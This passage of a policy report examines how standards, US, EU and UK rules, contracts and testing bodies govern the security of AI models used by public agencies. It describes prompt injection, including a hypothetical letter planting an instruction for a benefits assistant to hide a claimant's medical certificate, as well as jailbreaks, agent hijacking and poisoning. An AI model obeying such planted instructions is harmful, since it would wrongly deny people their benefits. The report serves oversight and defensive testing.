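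The government planned from the start to take the code to ETSI, a European standards body whose members include companies, government departments and universities. ETSI's committee on securing AI turned it into a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025. A committee can approve a technical specification by itself, but a full European standard has to go to the national standards bodies, which comment on the text and then cast votes weighted by country. They approved it, and ETSI announced the standard, EN 304 223, in January 2026. The process took about 20 months from British consultation to European standard. The national bodies must now adopt it as their own standard and withdraw any that conflict with it, but organisations have to follow it only if a law or contract requires it.

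The provisions are easier to check than most guidance because the verbs have fixed meanings. "Shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Under the code, operators "shall" test a system before they deploy it, with the developer's support, and "should" use independent testers with relevant skills. The benefits office would therefore fail if it launched its letter assistant untested, but not merely because its own staff did the testing.

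An assessor can establish only that a test took place, because the provisions don't set a number of attacks to try or a share that the system must resist. An office that ran a dozen feeble attacks on its assistant could therefore claim to comply. Compliance with a few other provisions can be checked definitively. For example, developers who release parts of a model must publish cryptographic hashes for them, which are short fingerprints computed from a file. Anyone who downloads the file can recompute its fingerprint and compare it with the published one. This check can reveal tampering after release, but not what the developer put in the file.

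### European standards for Article 15

The European Union started with a law, the AI Act, whose Article 15 requires "high-risk" AI systems, including many used in public benefits and policing, to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The article lists attacks that providers must guard against where relevant, including poisoned training data, tampered components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. It leaves the definition of "appropriate" to harmonised standards, which the European Commission requests from the standards bodies. If a provider follows such a standard, regulators presume that its system meets the corresponding part of the law.

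In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two of the official European standards bodies, to write standards for the EU's AI Act by the end of April 2025. Their joint committee, JTC 21, drafts the standards. National standards bodies nominate its experts, many of whom work for companies that will have to comply. Each draft goes out for public comment and a weighted vote by the national bodies, normally followed by a second vote on the final text. The Commission then decides whether to list the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Following a standard creates a legal presumption of conformity with the requirements it covers only if the standard is listed.

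JTC 21 missed the deadline. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC took exceptional measures to speed up the drafts, including letting a draft that passes the first vote go straight to publication. They aimed to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's duties for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were not ready.

The draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, is harder to write than ETSI's EN 304 223. A company that follows a harmonised standard can rely on it in front of a regulator, so if the standard only required providers to "test the system", a provider could meet a legal duty with a dozen weak attacks. If it required a particular result, the committee would have to agree on a measurement that works for both a CV screener and a border-control system. This difficulty and the larger number of voters probably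 explain some of the delay. EN 304 223 cannot take the draft's place, because ETSI did not write it in response to the Commission's request, and following it brings no presumption that a system satisfies Article 15.

The international bodies ISO and IEC write standards through committees in which each participating country has one vote. A standard normally passes if two-thirds of those voting approve and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Their best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001 of 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, and auditors can certify organisations against it. The certificate shows that an organisation assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and reviews its work, but the organisation's models may still be easy to fool. ISO/IEC 27090 directly covers attacks such as poisoning and evasion, but it is guidance and contains no requirements for auditors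 to certify against.

### Whether standards should wait for measurement

None of these texts specifies what level of attack a model must withstand. Some people conclude that it is too early for standards, because nobody can yet measure the resistance to attack that standards are supposed to guarantee.

Their best evidence is that one team of researchers got past 13 published defences, each of which had looked sound to the people who tested it. A standard written at the time might have required some of these defences, and agencies would have paid for protection that did not work. RA-5 shows how box-ticking could happen even when everyone acts in good faith. The office produces its scan reports, the assessor finds them in order, and the official who authorises the system takes "vulnerability scanning: satisfied" to apply to the model.

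Detailed standards can quickly become outdated. NIST reported that participants in the January 2026 workshop asked it not to make the profile too specific, because detailed text would soon stop being useful. The overlay outline identifies attacks by their codes in the 2025 edition of NIST's attack catalogue. On 9 November 2026, before any full draft of the overlay had appeared, NIST (2026) released a draft of the next edition, with a new index of attacks on agents and a comment period running to 18 December. The overlay's references will therefore need checking before it is published.

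Voluntary drafts may also become obligations. Mondaq's legal commentary *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* says that regulators, federal agencies and people suing over a breach may treat the Cyber AI Profile as the benchmark for reasonable care. SP 800-53 already reaches contractors through procurement rules, according to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, which discusses another NIST draft, on the data centres that run AI. A weak test that enters contracts this way may take years to remove.

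The main argument for writing standards now comes from what agencies do without them. Agencies kept adopting AI before NIST had published a full draft overlay for any kind of system. In the cases of GSA's unrequested chatbot and FEMA's disaster-planning tool, the buyers lacked terms to put in a contract. A standard clause on retesting after every change would have helped FEMA even if nobody could say what a good score was. Small agencies would benefit most, because they can't write such clauses themselves. Workshop participants similarly told NIST that smaller and overstretched organisations especially needed practical material.

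Missing standards can also cause delays. In its part of the NIST workshop slides, CAISI says that security problems already hinder the adoption of agents. The clearest example of delay is in Europe, where it threatens protection. A legislature passed security requirements, but the standards came late, and the Commission then asked to postpone the requirements. The delay would have been longer if the standards had been put off until measurement improved.

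CAISI compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with leading American ones and found the DeepSeek models easier to hijack and jailbreak. Such a comparison can help an agency choose between two products, but it is a much weaker basis for a pass mark because the result depends on which attacks the testers tried and how hard they tried them. Participants at the NIST workshop described testing as a common difficulty and discussed benchmarks and certifications as possible aids.

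The two sides are partly arguing about different requirements in the same standard. An assessor can check in an afternoon whether the letter assistant has permission to change bank details, and the check will be just as useful in five years. The same is true of checking whether an office keeps a retraining log, or whether its contract obliges the supplier to announce a new version of the model. Agencies lose little by adopting such requirements immediately, so the delays at NIST and JTC 21 look harmful. But if a committee set a required rate of resistance to planted instructions today, the figure would reflect the attacks its members knew about, and suppliers would have a strong reason to train their models to pass that particular test.

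## Which rules bind a public agency

In the United States, Congress can make a voluntary standard binding by statute, and the White House or a department's leaders can do it by instruction. An agency can also bind a supplier to a standard by writing it into a contract.

In September 2026, the Pentagon made its guide to adapting cybersecurity requirements for AI binding on teams that write proprietary software for the department. A new instruction lets these teams use only AI services that were developed with the guide's requirements and formally authorised, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. A team that disregards the guide loses permission to use the AI service.

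An agency's instructions are easier to undo than a statute. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a "barrier removal SWAT team" that can waive "nonstatutory requirements" slowing the adoption of AI, according to the War Department (the Pentagon's other official name). The team can waive the department's own rules but not an act of Congress. Hegseth said the barriers included obstacles in authorisation and testing.

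### The information-security law

The main security duty on American civilian agencies comes from the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA), which updated a 2002 law. It makes the head of each agency responsible for protecting the agency's information and systems in proportion to the harm an intrusion could cause. This covers systems that a contractor runs on the agency's behalf, including rented models. Agencies must test their security controls at least once a year, and an inspector general or outside auditor evaluates each agency's security programme annually.

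FISMA also made NIST's catalogue of controls, SP 800-53, compulsory. The law requires agencies to follow the security standards that the Secretary of Commerce issues, and one of those standards, FIPS 200, requires them to choose their controls from the catalogue. OMB's Circular A-130 requires a senior official to authorise each system before it runs. A federal benefits office that launched its letter assistant without an authorisation to operate would be breaking a binding rule, even though NIST has no power to give the office orders. An agency will have to use a NIST AI overlay only if its own leaders or OMB require it.

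### OMB's rules for high-impact AI

OMB added duties specific to AI on 3 April 2025 in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, usually called M-25-21. The memorandum does not cover national security systems, and its rules on high-impact AI do not apply to the intelligence agencies.

An agency has to determine whether each use of AI is high-impact. A use is high-impact if the AI's output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action that has a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These include civil rights, privacy, access to jobs and government services, health, public safety and sensitive information. The test applies whether or not a person oversees the use.

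OMB also lists 15 categories of use that it presumes to be high-impact when the AI is a principal basis for what the agency does. They include deciding claims for benefits, detecting fraud against government services and identifying people by their faces in public places. An official who thinks a use in one of these categories falls outside the definition must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, and the agency must publish a summary. In the latest inventory, agencies labeled about one use in eight as high-impact. The following seven practices are optional for the rest.

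| Practice | What the agency must do | What it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Run tests that reflect expected real-world outcomes, and plan for the risks | Accuracy |
| Impact assessment | Record the purpose, data quality, costs and effects on privacy and civil rights | Fairness and privacy |
| Monitoring | Look for harm to performance and security, and for changes after deployment | Accuracy, fairness and security |
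| Staff training | Teach operators to interpret the output and manage its risks | Accuracy |
| Human oversight | Keep people accountable and, where practicable, add a fail-safe | Safety, and security if the fail-safe also stops a hijacked system |
| Appeals | Give affected people a timely human review where appropriate | Fairness |
| Public feedback | Let users and the public comment where appropriate | Fairness and usability |

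OMB mentions security by name for only one of the seven practices, monitoring. Agencies can still justify including attacks in their other checks, because OMB's list of sources of risk includes deliberately inducing a model to misclassify an input. But OMB leaves out risks to the privacy, security and confidentiality of training data and inputs. Under M-25-21, evading a fraud model is therefore a risk of using AI, while extracting claimants' medical details from that model falls under FISMA and privacy law. OMB separately advises agencies to assess whether their models might reveal training data, but does not require it.

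This division makes some sense, since M-25-21 mostly covers decisions and FISMA covers information and systems. Prompt injection does not fit the division well, because one planted sentence can both distort a decision and leak information.

An agency that rents a model can still do the required testing. OMB allows it to either send queries to the service and study the answers, or give its test data to the vendor and get the results back. Querying the service would also work for tests involving planted instructions. If the agency hands over its test data, the vendor is testing its own product.

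### Review, waivers and the duty to stop

Before anyone accepts the risk of a high-impact use, a reviewer within the agency who took no part in developing it must examine the impact assessment. The agency must include any comments from the reviewer in the file and show them to the person accepting the risk, who can sign regardless of them.

This signature is separate from the authorisation to operate. Under NIST's rules, only the authorising official can accept a system's security risk, whereas OMB wants trained officials "at the lowest appropriate level" to accept risk for AI uses. Different people may therefore sign, based on different evidence. In the benefits office, the person accepting the AI risk might have seen error rates but no results from attacks, while the authorising official might have seen vulnerability scans of the server but nothing about the model.

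A chief AI officer can waive any of the practices for a particular system after finding in writing that compliance would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would interfere unacceptably with critical operations. The officer can't delegate this power and must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. Agencies also publish summaries of their waivers, and OMB collects information about them alongside the annual inventory, under its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026).

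Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they had put the practices in place. If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency must safely stop using the AI function. The rule is strict as written, but each agency decides whether it complies, and OMB sees the documentation only through periodic reviews, the inventory or a specific request.

Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. People must be able to opt out where possible, and the agency should still apply the practices where practicable. This exemption is hard to defend on security grounds for an assistant that reads real letters, because an attacker can plant an instruction in a letter as easily during a pilot as afterwards. The authorisation requirement still applies to pilots that run on agency systems.

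OMB's rules replaced a stricter set from the Biden administration. Lee, Huffman and colleagues (2025), in *OMB issues first Trump 2.0-era requirements for federal agency AI procurement, use*, list the duties OMB dropped, including assessing a system's effect on equity and telling people when AI contributed to a decision against them. Those duties protected fairness more than security. Lee and colleagues also note that the new memos never mention NIST, whereas the old ones referred agencies to its AI risk framework. FISMA is therefore the main remaining link between NIST's security work and a civilian agency's models.

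None of the later documents appears to remove any of the seven practices. In December 2025 OMB issued M-26-04, which adds contract terms on the truthfulness and neutrality of language models. In August 2026 the director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets civil service hiring policy, advised agencies on when AI in hiring is high-impact. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026) states that M-25-21 prevails wherever the two conflict.

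In June 2026, the president replaced the Biden-era memorandum on military and intelligence systems, along with its guidance (Edwards, 2026, *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*). The new memorandum, NSPM-11, requires testing for security and reliability. It also calls for contract clauses to ensure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or "materially modify" an AI system, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* (2026). Such a clause could stop a supplier from quietly replacing a model the agency has already tested, but it could also delay a security fix, depending on its wording.

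### The 2026 defence act

Congress has been much more specific about attacks on models when legislating for the Pentagon. The annual defence act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, contains three relevant sections.

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) requires the Department of Defense to adopt a department-wide policy on the cybersecurity of AI. The policy must address prompt injection, jailbreaks, model extraction, tampering, data leakage, supply-chain attacks and "serialization attacks", in which malicious code hidden in a saved model file runs when a user loads the file. It must also set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring. M-25-21 contains no comparable list. Congress gave the department 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to develop and implement the policy, and until 31 August to report on how well its existing practices work.

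*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the department to develop a security framework for the AI it acquires, covering software, weights and training data, and then to amend its procurement rules so that contractors have to follow it. The framework must draw on NIST's SP 800 publications as far as feasible, which would make more of NIST's advice binding on contractors. The strictest requirements must offer protection similar to that of national security systems. The department must also weigh the framework's benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI down.

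Crowell & Moring's *CMMC For AI* (2026) points out a weakness in Section 1513, which sets no deadline for the framework or the contract rules, only for a status update that was due on 16 June 2026. Congress wanted the department to build on existing schemes such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), under which defence contractors have their security assessed. CMMC started with a provision in the fiscal 2020 act and took years to come into effect. On 13 July 2026, the Pentagon suspended CMMC's second phase and began a review to reduce the burden on contractors, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*.

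Under *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), a team drawn from across the department must write a common method for assessing AI models, including their security. The dates are:

- 1 June 2026 to set up the team
- 1 January 2027 to name the offices that will lead on particular kinds of AI
- 1 June 2027 to finish the assessment method
- 1 January 2028 to assess all "major" AI systems

To count as major, a system must have at least 500 users in the department each year, support its operations or administration, and be tied to an information system whose compromise would do serious harm. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) object that some of the most powerful systems might be open to only a few people and so escape assessment. They also doubt that a method due 18 months after enactment can keep up with companies that release new models several times a year. The second worry seems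 less serious for security than for performance, because testers can reuse a procedure for attacking models on new ones, provided they keep updating the attacks.

Outsiders cannot easily tell which deadlines the Pentagon has met, because the reports, updates and briefings go to congressional committees and Congress did not require the department to publish them. *Binders won't stop bullets*, a summer opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, noted that the June date for the section 1513 update had passed, but not whether the update had arrived. The public record also does not show whether the section 1512 policy and report were on time, or whether the assessment team existed by 1 June. GAO found in October 2026 that the official who must lead that team already had trouble with staffing and coordination on responsible AI.

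Section 1521 of the same act requires timelines for officials who authorise cloud-hosted systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). An official could soon have a fixed time to authorise a cloud-hosted model but no finished department-wide method for assessing it until mid-2027.

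### What contracts can require

FISMA and M-25-21 impose duties on agencies. An agency normally needs a contract term to require a supplier to allow test attacks on its model, announce a new version or report a break-in.

OMB's purchasing memo, M-25-22, covers solicitations issued after 1 October 2025, and agencies must now decide at the outset whether a purchase involves high-impact AI, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. Lee and colleagues add that contracts must permanently bar suppliers from training commercial models on an agency's non-public data without its consent. This protects confidentiality because a model cannot leak claimants' letters if it has never learned from them. M-25-22 also encourages agencies to keep monitoring a product after the award, which FEMA found it could not require of its vendor.

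In March 2026 GSA published a draft clause that went further, intended for the Multiple Award Schedule, the pre-negotiated contracts from which many agencies order. According to FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*, the clause would set rules on intellectual property, the use of government data and the reporting of security incidents. It would also require suppliers to accept use of their technology for "any lawful Government purpose", the issue behind the administration's break with Anthropic.

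The draft clause would also give the government a right to evaluate the AI for bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content and "other factors determined by the Government". It does not list resistance to attack, though the government could presumably add that under the last phrase. Suppliers commonly forbid customers to attempt jailbreaks, so a security tester would want explicit permission before attempting them in large numbers. To be useful to the tester, the right would also have to cover access to the version the agency uses, including its filters and standing instructions. GSA did not answer FedScoop's questions about how it evaluates models or whether it would publish the results.

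OMB has been firmer about political neutrality. Agencies must put the truthfulness and neutrality requirements of M-26-04 into new contracts for language models, and OMB asks them to treat compliance as a condition of payment. A supplier that refuses to correct a fault can lose the contract. In October 2026, the Pentagon sent its buyers guidance on applying these rules, according to Harper's *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026) describes ready-made wording for solicitations and contracts.

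A company that resells another developer's model may have to disclose the filters, standing instructions and fine-tuning it has added. This may help security testers, who need to know about these additions to design a good attack. Still, the Pentagon has contract templates ready for the neutrality requirements, while the section 1513 security rules have no due date.

### The European Union and Britain

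The EU's AI Act divides duties between the "provider", which develops a system or puts its name on it, and the "deployer", which uses it. Under Article 15, the provider must make a high-risk system resistant to attack. A public body that buys such a system must follow the instructions for use, assign trained people to oversee it, monitor how it works, and keep its logs for at least six months. If the body has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the regulator.

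Public bodies must also register their use of most high-risk systems in an EU database and, before first use, assess the likely effects on people's fundamental rights. That assessment covers who might suffer harm, how staff will oversee the system and what the body will do if things go wrong, but it does not test security. A public body that builds its own model, as DWP did for its urgent messages, would also be a provider under the Act and would have to meet Article 15 itself.

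These duties were due to start in August 2026 but were postponed. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include public benefits, policing and border control, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems meant for public authorities that are already on the market by then have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless their design changes significantly sooner. Each member state also decides how far its regulators can fine public bodies. American agencies have therefore had binding rules for high-impact AI well before European agencies, although the European rules are law and OMB can rescind its memo at any time, as it did with the previous one.

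Britain has no general AI statute, and its government relies mostly on policies for its own departments. The Secure by Design policy requires central departments to build security into new digital services from the beginning. The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires them to publish a record of any tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or deals with the public directly. DWP's published accounts of its letter and message tools are such records. The records have a section on risks, but a department can complete it without describing any attack on the model.

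In Britain, the strongest duty comes from data protection law, which applies whenever a model processes personal data. Departments must take security measures appropriate to the risk and assess high-risk processing before starting it, and the information regulator can enforce both requirements. The law has no rules specific to models, and the government's AI security code, which has such rules, remains voluntary.

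### An assistant that only drafts decisions

Suppose the benefits office is federal and its assistant drafts decisions on claims as well as replies to letters. The assistant reads a claim, summarises the evidence and proposes a refusal because there is no valid medical certificate. A caseworker signs the refusal. The office's managers argue that the tool is not high-impact because it only drafts, so they can skip the seven practices.

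OMB presumes that AI used to decide benefit claims is high-impact, but an agency can try to rebut that presumption. Under a footnote in M-25-21, AI can form part of such a process without being a principal basis for the decision.

OPM's hiring memo has the most detailed account of when a use of AI is high-impact. It gives OPM's view and is not an OMB ruling, though OPM consulted OMB, and its reasoning is not specific to hiring. Kupor calls the test "functional, not formal". The test is whether the official's own judgement or the AI's output supplied the justification for the decision. An official who reads the source documents, would reach the same result from them and records reasons that refer to them is not relying mainly on the AI. If officials in practice approve the AI's output without that review, the use is high-impact, regardless of the written procedure.

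A caseworker who gets 60 drafts in a seven-hour day has seven minutes for each. If a typical file is 40 pages long, she is probably reading little more than the summary, and the managers' argument fails, though it might hold if she got ten drafts a day.

Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, thinks this reasoning exempts too many tools. He told FedScoop (*OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use*, 2026) that agencies often conclude a tool is not high-impact if it doesn't make the decision directly, even though such a tool can strongly affect the outcome. OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, thinks instead that "overly cautious" agencies apply the label too broadly, to any AI used in hiring. Kupor's test is stricter than Anex-Ries's criticism suggests, since a signature alone doesn't satisfy it. But the agency applies the test to its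 own procedures, and the office that wants the assistant has an incentive to describe its caseworkers as careful readers.

Security also depends largely on whether the caseworker opens the file. Suppose a woman's violent former partner sends the office a letter about her, containing a hidden instruction to the assistant to leave her medical certificate out of the summary. A caseworker who opens the file will find the certificate even if she never notices the instruction, but one who reads only the draft will sign the refusal. So the conditions that would take the assistant outside the high-impact category also make it harder to attack, and an office that can't meet them has a greater need for the testing it hopes to avoid.

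The managers also overlook the assistant's unchecked changes to bank details. These changes rest entirely on the model's output and determine whether a claimant receives her money, so they make a stronger case for the high-impact label than the drafting does. Even if the office stopped using the assistant to change bank details, it would still need an authorisation to operate for the whole system.

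European law would probably cover the drafting too. The AI Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work for a decision, but not those that profile people, and an assistant that weighs a claimant's health or income to propose a decision very likely profiles them. In Britain, a draft that significantly influences the decision would require a published record. The American office needs more evidence than its European or British counterpart to settle whether the rules apply, but that evidence is easy to collect. It could count, in a few hundred closed claims, how often the caseworker opened the original documents before signing.

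## Who checks a model's security

The agency that runs the benefits assistant has the legal duty to test it, but other organisations may have examined parts of it before it goes into use. A private assessor has probably checked the supplier's cloud service, a government institute may have tested the model before its release, and a team at GSA may have approved the model for federal use. These organisations have different mandates, access and skills, and many of them do not share their results.

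### The agency's own assessors

An agency's assessors can examine more of the system than anyone else. They can read the assistant's standing instructions, search its logs, interview caseworkers and put test letters through the real scanner, though they normally can't see a rented model's weights. Most come from conventional security, and they work through a list of controls that mostly have nothing to do with machine learning. Agencies rarely publish the assessors' reports, which would show an attacker where to look. Inspectors general publish many of their annual reviews, but these seldom discuss a particular model.

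In October 2026 Michael Duffy, the acting federal chief information security officer, announced that agencies' security chiefs had formed a working group on how to govern AI systems. The deadline for OMB's practices for high-impact AI had passed six months earlier. MeriTalk reports that the group will also consider how AI could speed up security decisions.

### GSA's testing team and USAi

GSA tests some models on behalf of many agencies. In August 2025 it launched USAi, a platform where federal staff can try language models from several companies. GSA called it an "evaluation suite" and offered it free. When GSA wrote its budget for fiscal 2027, fifteen pilot agencies were using USAi and others were on a waiting list, according to GovWin IQ's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors*. GSA planned to start charging for it that fiscal year, which began in October 2026.

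Zach Whitman, GSA's chief AI officer, described the testing in FedScoop's *Government coders are studying whether major AI models, including Grok, output hate*. A safety team evaluates models by "family", so Grok 3 and Grok 4 are tested together, and a safety board decides whether the family meets its standards. The team tests each model without standing instructions, then with ordinary ones, then with hostile ones. It looks at performance, resistance to attack and harmful output such as hate speech. GSA uses the models through Microsoft's, Amazon's and Google's clouds, so its testers get roughly what a paying customer gets.

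It makes sense to test a model under several sets of instructions. In July 2025, the chatbot Grok gave antisemitic and pro-Hitler answers, apparently because of a new line in its standing instructions not to shy away from certain claims. A test under the old instructions would have missed the problem.

GSA's public code repository includes what seems to be one of the team's red-teaming tools, but GSA has not said whether it will release any results.

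### CAISI

CAISI is the main civilian body that tests advanced models for the US government. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department set up after a 2023 executive order. Its first agreements, in August 2024, gave it access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. It became CAISI in June 2025. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models (NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*).

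Developers enter these agreements voluntarily and give CAISI things that ordinary customers can't get. NIST (2026) lists these in a March slide deck, including early access to models, confidential sharing of results, and a waiver of the terms of service so that CAISI can jailbreak models and probe them for weaknesses. Developers also often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, because testers can learn little about a model's knowledge of nerve agents if its safeguards block answers about them. The May agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

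A model without safeguards is useful for measuring dangerous knowledge, but it is not the version the benefits office rents. To find out how easily someone could jailbreak the office's version, testers have to leave the safeguards on. CAISI does both kinds of work. The slides list four types of evaluation:

- general ability in software engineering, reasoning and mathematics
- capabilities that matter for national security, in cyber, chemistry and biology
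- rapid assessments of new Chinese models
- the security of agents under attack

Among CAISI's evaluations, mainly those of agent hijacking address the kind of model security that agencies need to understand. For these, CAISI built a replica of Google's office software, filled it with thousands of invented files, and tried to hijack agents working inside it. NIST gave no breakdown of the 40 evaluations, so the total does not show that CAISI has tested 40 models against planted instructions.

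CAISI also chairs the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) task force. The founding members in November 2024 were the Pentagon and NSA, the Department of Energy with ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security with CISA, and the National Institutes of Health. More than ten agencies were taking part by May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Their staff can join evaluations and contribute knowledge that CAISI lacks, for instance about nuclear materials or critical infrastructure. One of the group's goals is to pass findings to the national security community, but an agency outside that community, such as a benefits office, may never see them.

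CAISI also uses expertise from outside government. It has research agreements with the testing organisation METR, the think tank RAND, Carnegie Mellon University and the testing company Scale AI, among others. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the first benchmark from the Scale agreement, a set of 600 chemistry questions on a subject the government chose. It measures how much a model helps a novice with work that could be used for good or harm. The benchmark could help officials decide whether a model is dangerous, but it doesn't measure whether a letter can mislead the benefits assistant.

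The agreement most relevant to ordinary agencies is the one CAISI signed with GSA in March 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), CAISI helps GSA develop ways to evaluate models' performance and security on the tasks people carry out on USAi. GSA's announcement also lists help with choosing and interpreting benchmarks, hands-on testing in "real federal workflows", and checklists that other agencies can use. CAISI supplies the tools and methods, and GSA evaluates the models.

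CAISI has little money or authority for this work. Its budget is $10 million a year, and it has had no permanent head since its last director resigned, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Neither agencies nor developers have to act on its findings. When the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, CAISI seems to have tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline, but its results had little influence on the decision, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

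CAISI's results have also become harder to see. In June 2026, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while they implemented a new executive order, but testing continued internally (Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*). The White House also had CAISI take down its May announcement of the three new agreements. Cairncross's office later refused to release key documents about the administration's voluntary testing framework, despite an earlier agreement with a non-profit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

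ABC News slightly overstated the case when it reported in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. On 24 November, CAISI released draft guidance for comment on measuring how much AI helps people with a task (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026)). CAISI's page on NIST's website also lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, so the instruction to stop publishing either came after that assessment or allowed exceptions. But an agency choosing between two new American models probably can't look up how CAISI thinks they compare. By autumn the administration was also moving some of CAISI's leadership closer to the White House (CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*), which bears on CAISI's independence.

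### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and, like CAISI, tests advanced models that developers supply voluntarily. Microsoft signed an agreement with it at about the same time as its American one, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. Transformer puts the institute's funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times, while ABC News puts the funding at about eight times.

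The institute also gets more public credit than CAISI. According to Transformer, OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the institute found and none that CAISI found. This is some evidence that the British testers are finding more, but the difference may partly reflect what each body lets developers disclose. CAISI shares its results confidentially, and a developer might fix a flaw that CAISI reported without mentioning it.

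Britain's AI Security Institute publishes research, evaluations of some models, and Inspect, a free program for testing models. It can't block a model, and it doesn't approve the systems that British departments build. The departments' own security staff approve those systems, and since 2023 independent reviewers have also checked the most important ones under the GovAssure scheme. The reviewers use a cybersecurity framework that covers systems of every kind.

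### Cyber agencies and federally funded research centres

The NSA's main advantage as a checker is its knowledge of foreign attackers, much of it classified. A civilian benefits office is outside the remit of the NSA's AI centre and would normally see only the centre's public guidance. CISA is more useful to such an office because it runs simulated attacks on civilian agencies' networks and sometimes publishes the lessons without naming the agency. These exercises grew out of ordinary network security, however, and may not test the model at all if the team can get into the claims database through an old web server instead of fooling the assistant.

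Agencies can also turn to federally funded research and development centres, which private organisations run for the government under long-term agreements. MITRE, a non-profit, operates six of them. Procurement rules allow these centres unusual access to sensitive government data and suppliers' proprietary data, and in return bar them from competing with private companies. MITRE also maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI, with cases from real incidents and researchers' demonstrations. The centres often publish their methods, but findings about a particular system usually stay with the agency that paid for the work. An agency that doesn't sponsor a centre generally needs the sponsor's agreement to use it.

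### Accredited assessors and hired red teams

FedRAMP, a GSA programme, saves agencies from each assessing the same cloud service. In the traditional route, the supplier hires an accredited private assessor, which checks the service against controls from SP 800-53 and tries to break into it. Agencies then reuse the evidence when deciding whether to authorise their own use. Agencies can read the assessment, but the public sees little more than the service's entry in an online marketplace.

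The assessor's penetration test is a real attack on the system, but it was not designed with models in mind. FedRAMP's 2022 guidance for these tests lists six routes of attack, such as one customer breaking into another's data, none of which involves misleading a model. In August 2025 FedRAMP began giving priority to popular AI chat services. Its conditions for priority included single sign-on and role-based access, which are sensible requirements for any office software. A FedRAMP authorisation is therefore good evidence that strangers can't easily get into the computers that run a model, but very little evidence of how the model will respond to a letter written to mislead it.

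Specialist red-team firms start from the model. Their staff invent jailbreaks and planted instructions, and an agency can hire them to attack its finished system. The contract determines what the firm can access, and the client normally owns the report. These firms need no accreditation, so a buyer can't easily tell a skilled one from one that runs a list of well-known prompts. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) states that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on companies' own tests or on testers the companies choose, and proposes a body to accredit and fund evaluators. The claim leaves out CAISI and the British institute, but it is close to true for most of the products that agencies buy.

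Public competitions recruit many more attackers. At the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023, 2,244 people attacked eight language models in an exercise supported by the White House. Organisers often publish the results, since publicity is part of the purpose. But participants usually attack a model in a setting the organisers have built, and an agency can hardly invite thousands of strangers into a live claims system. The Pentagon ran a more controlled pilot, which it described in January 2025, in which more than 200 clinicians and health analysts tested three language models on summarising clinical notes and answering medical questions. Few were security specialists, but they could spot a dangerous summary that a hacker would miss.

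### Germany, South Korea and Singapore

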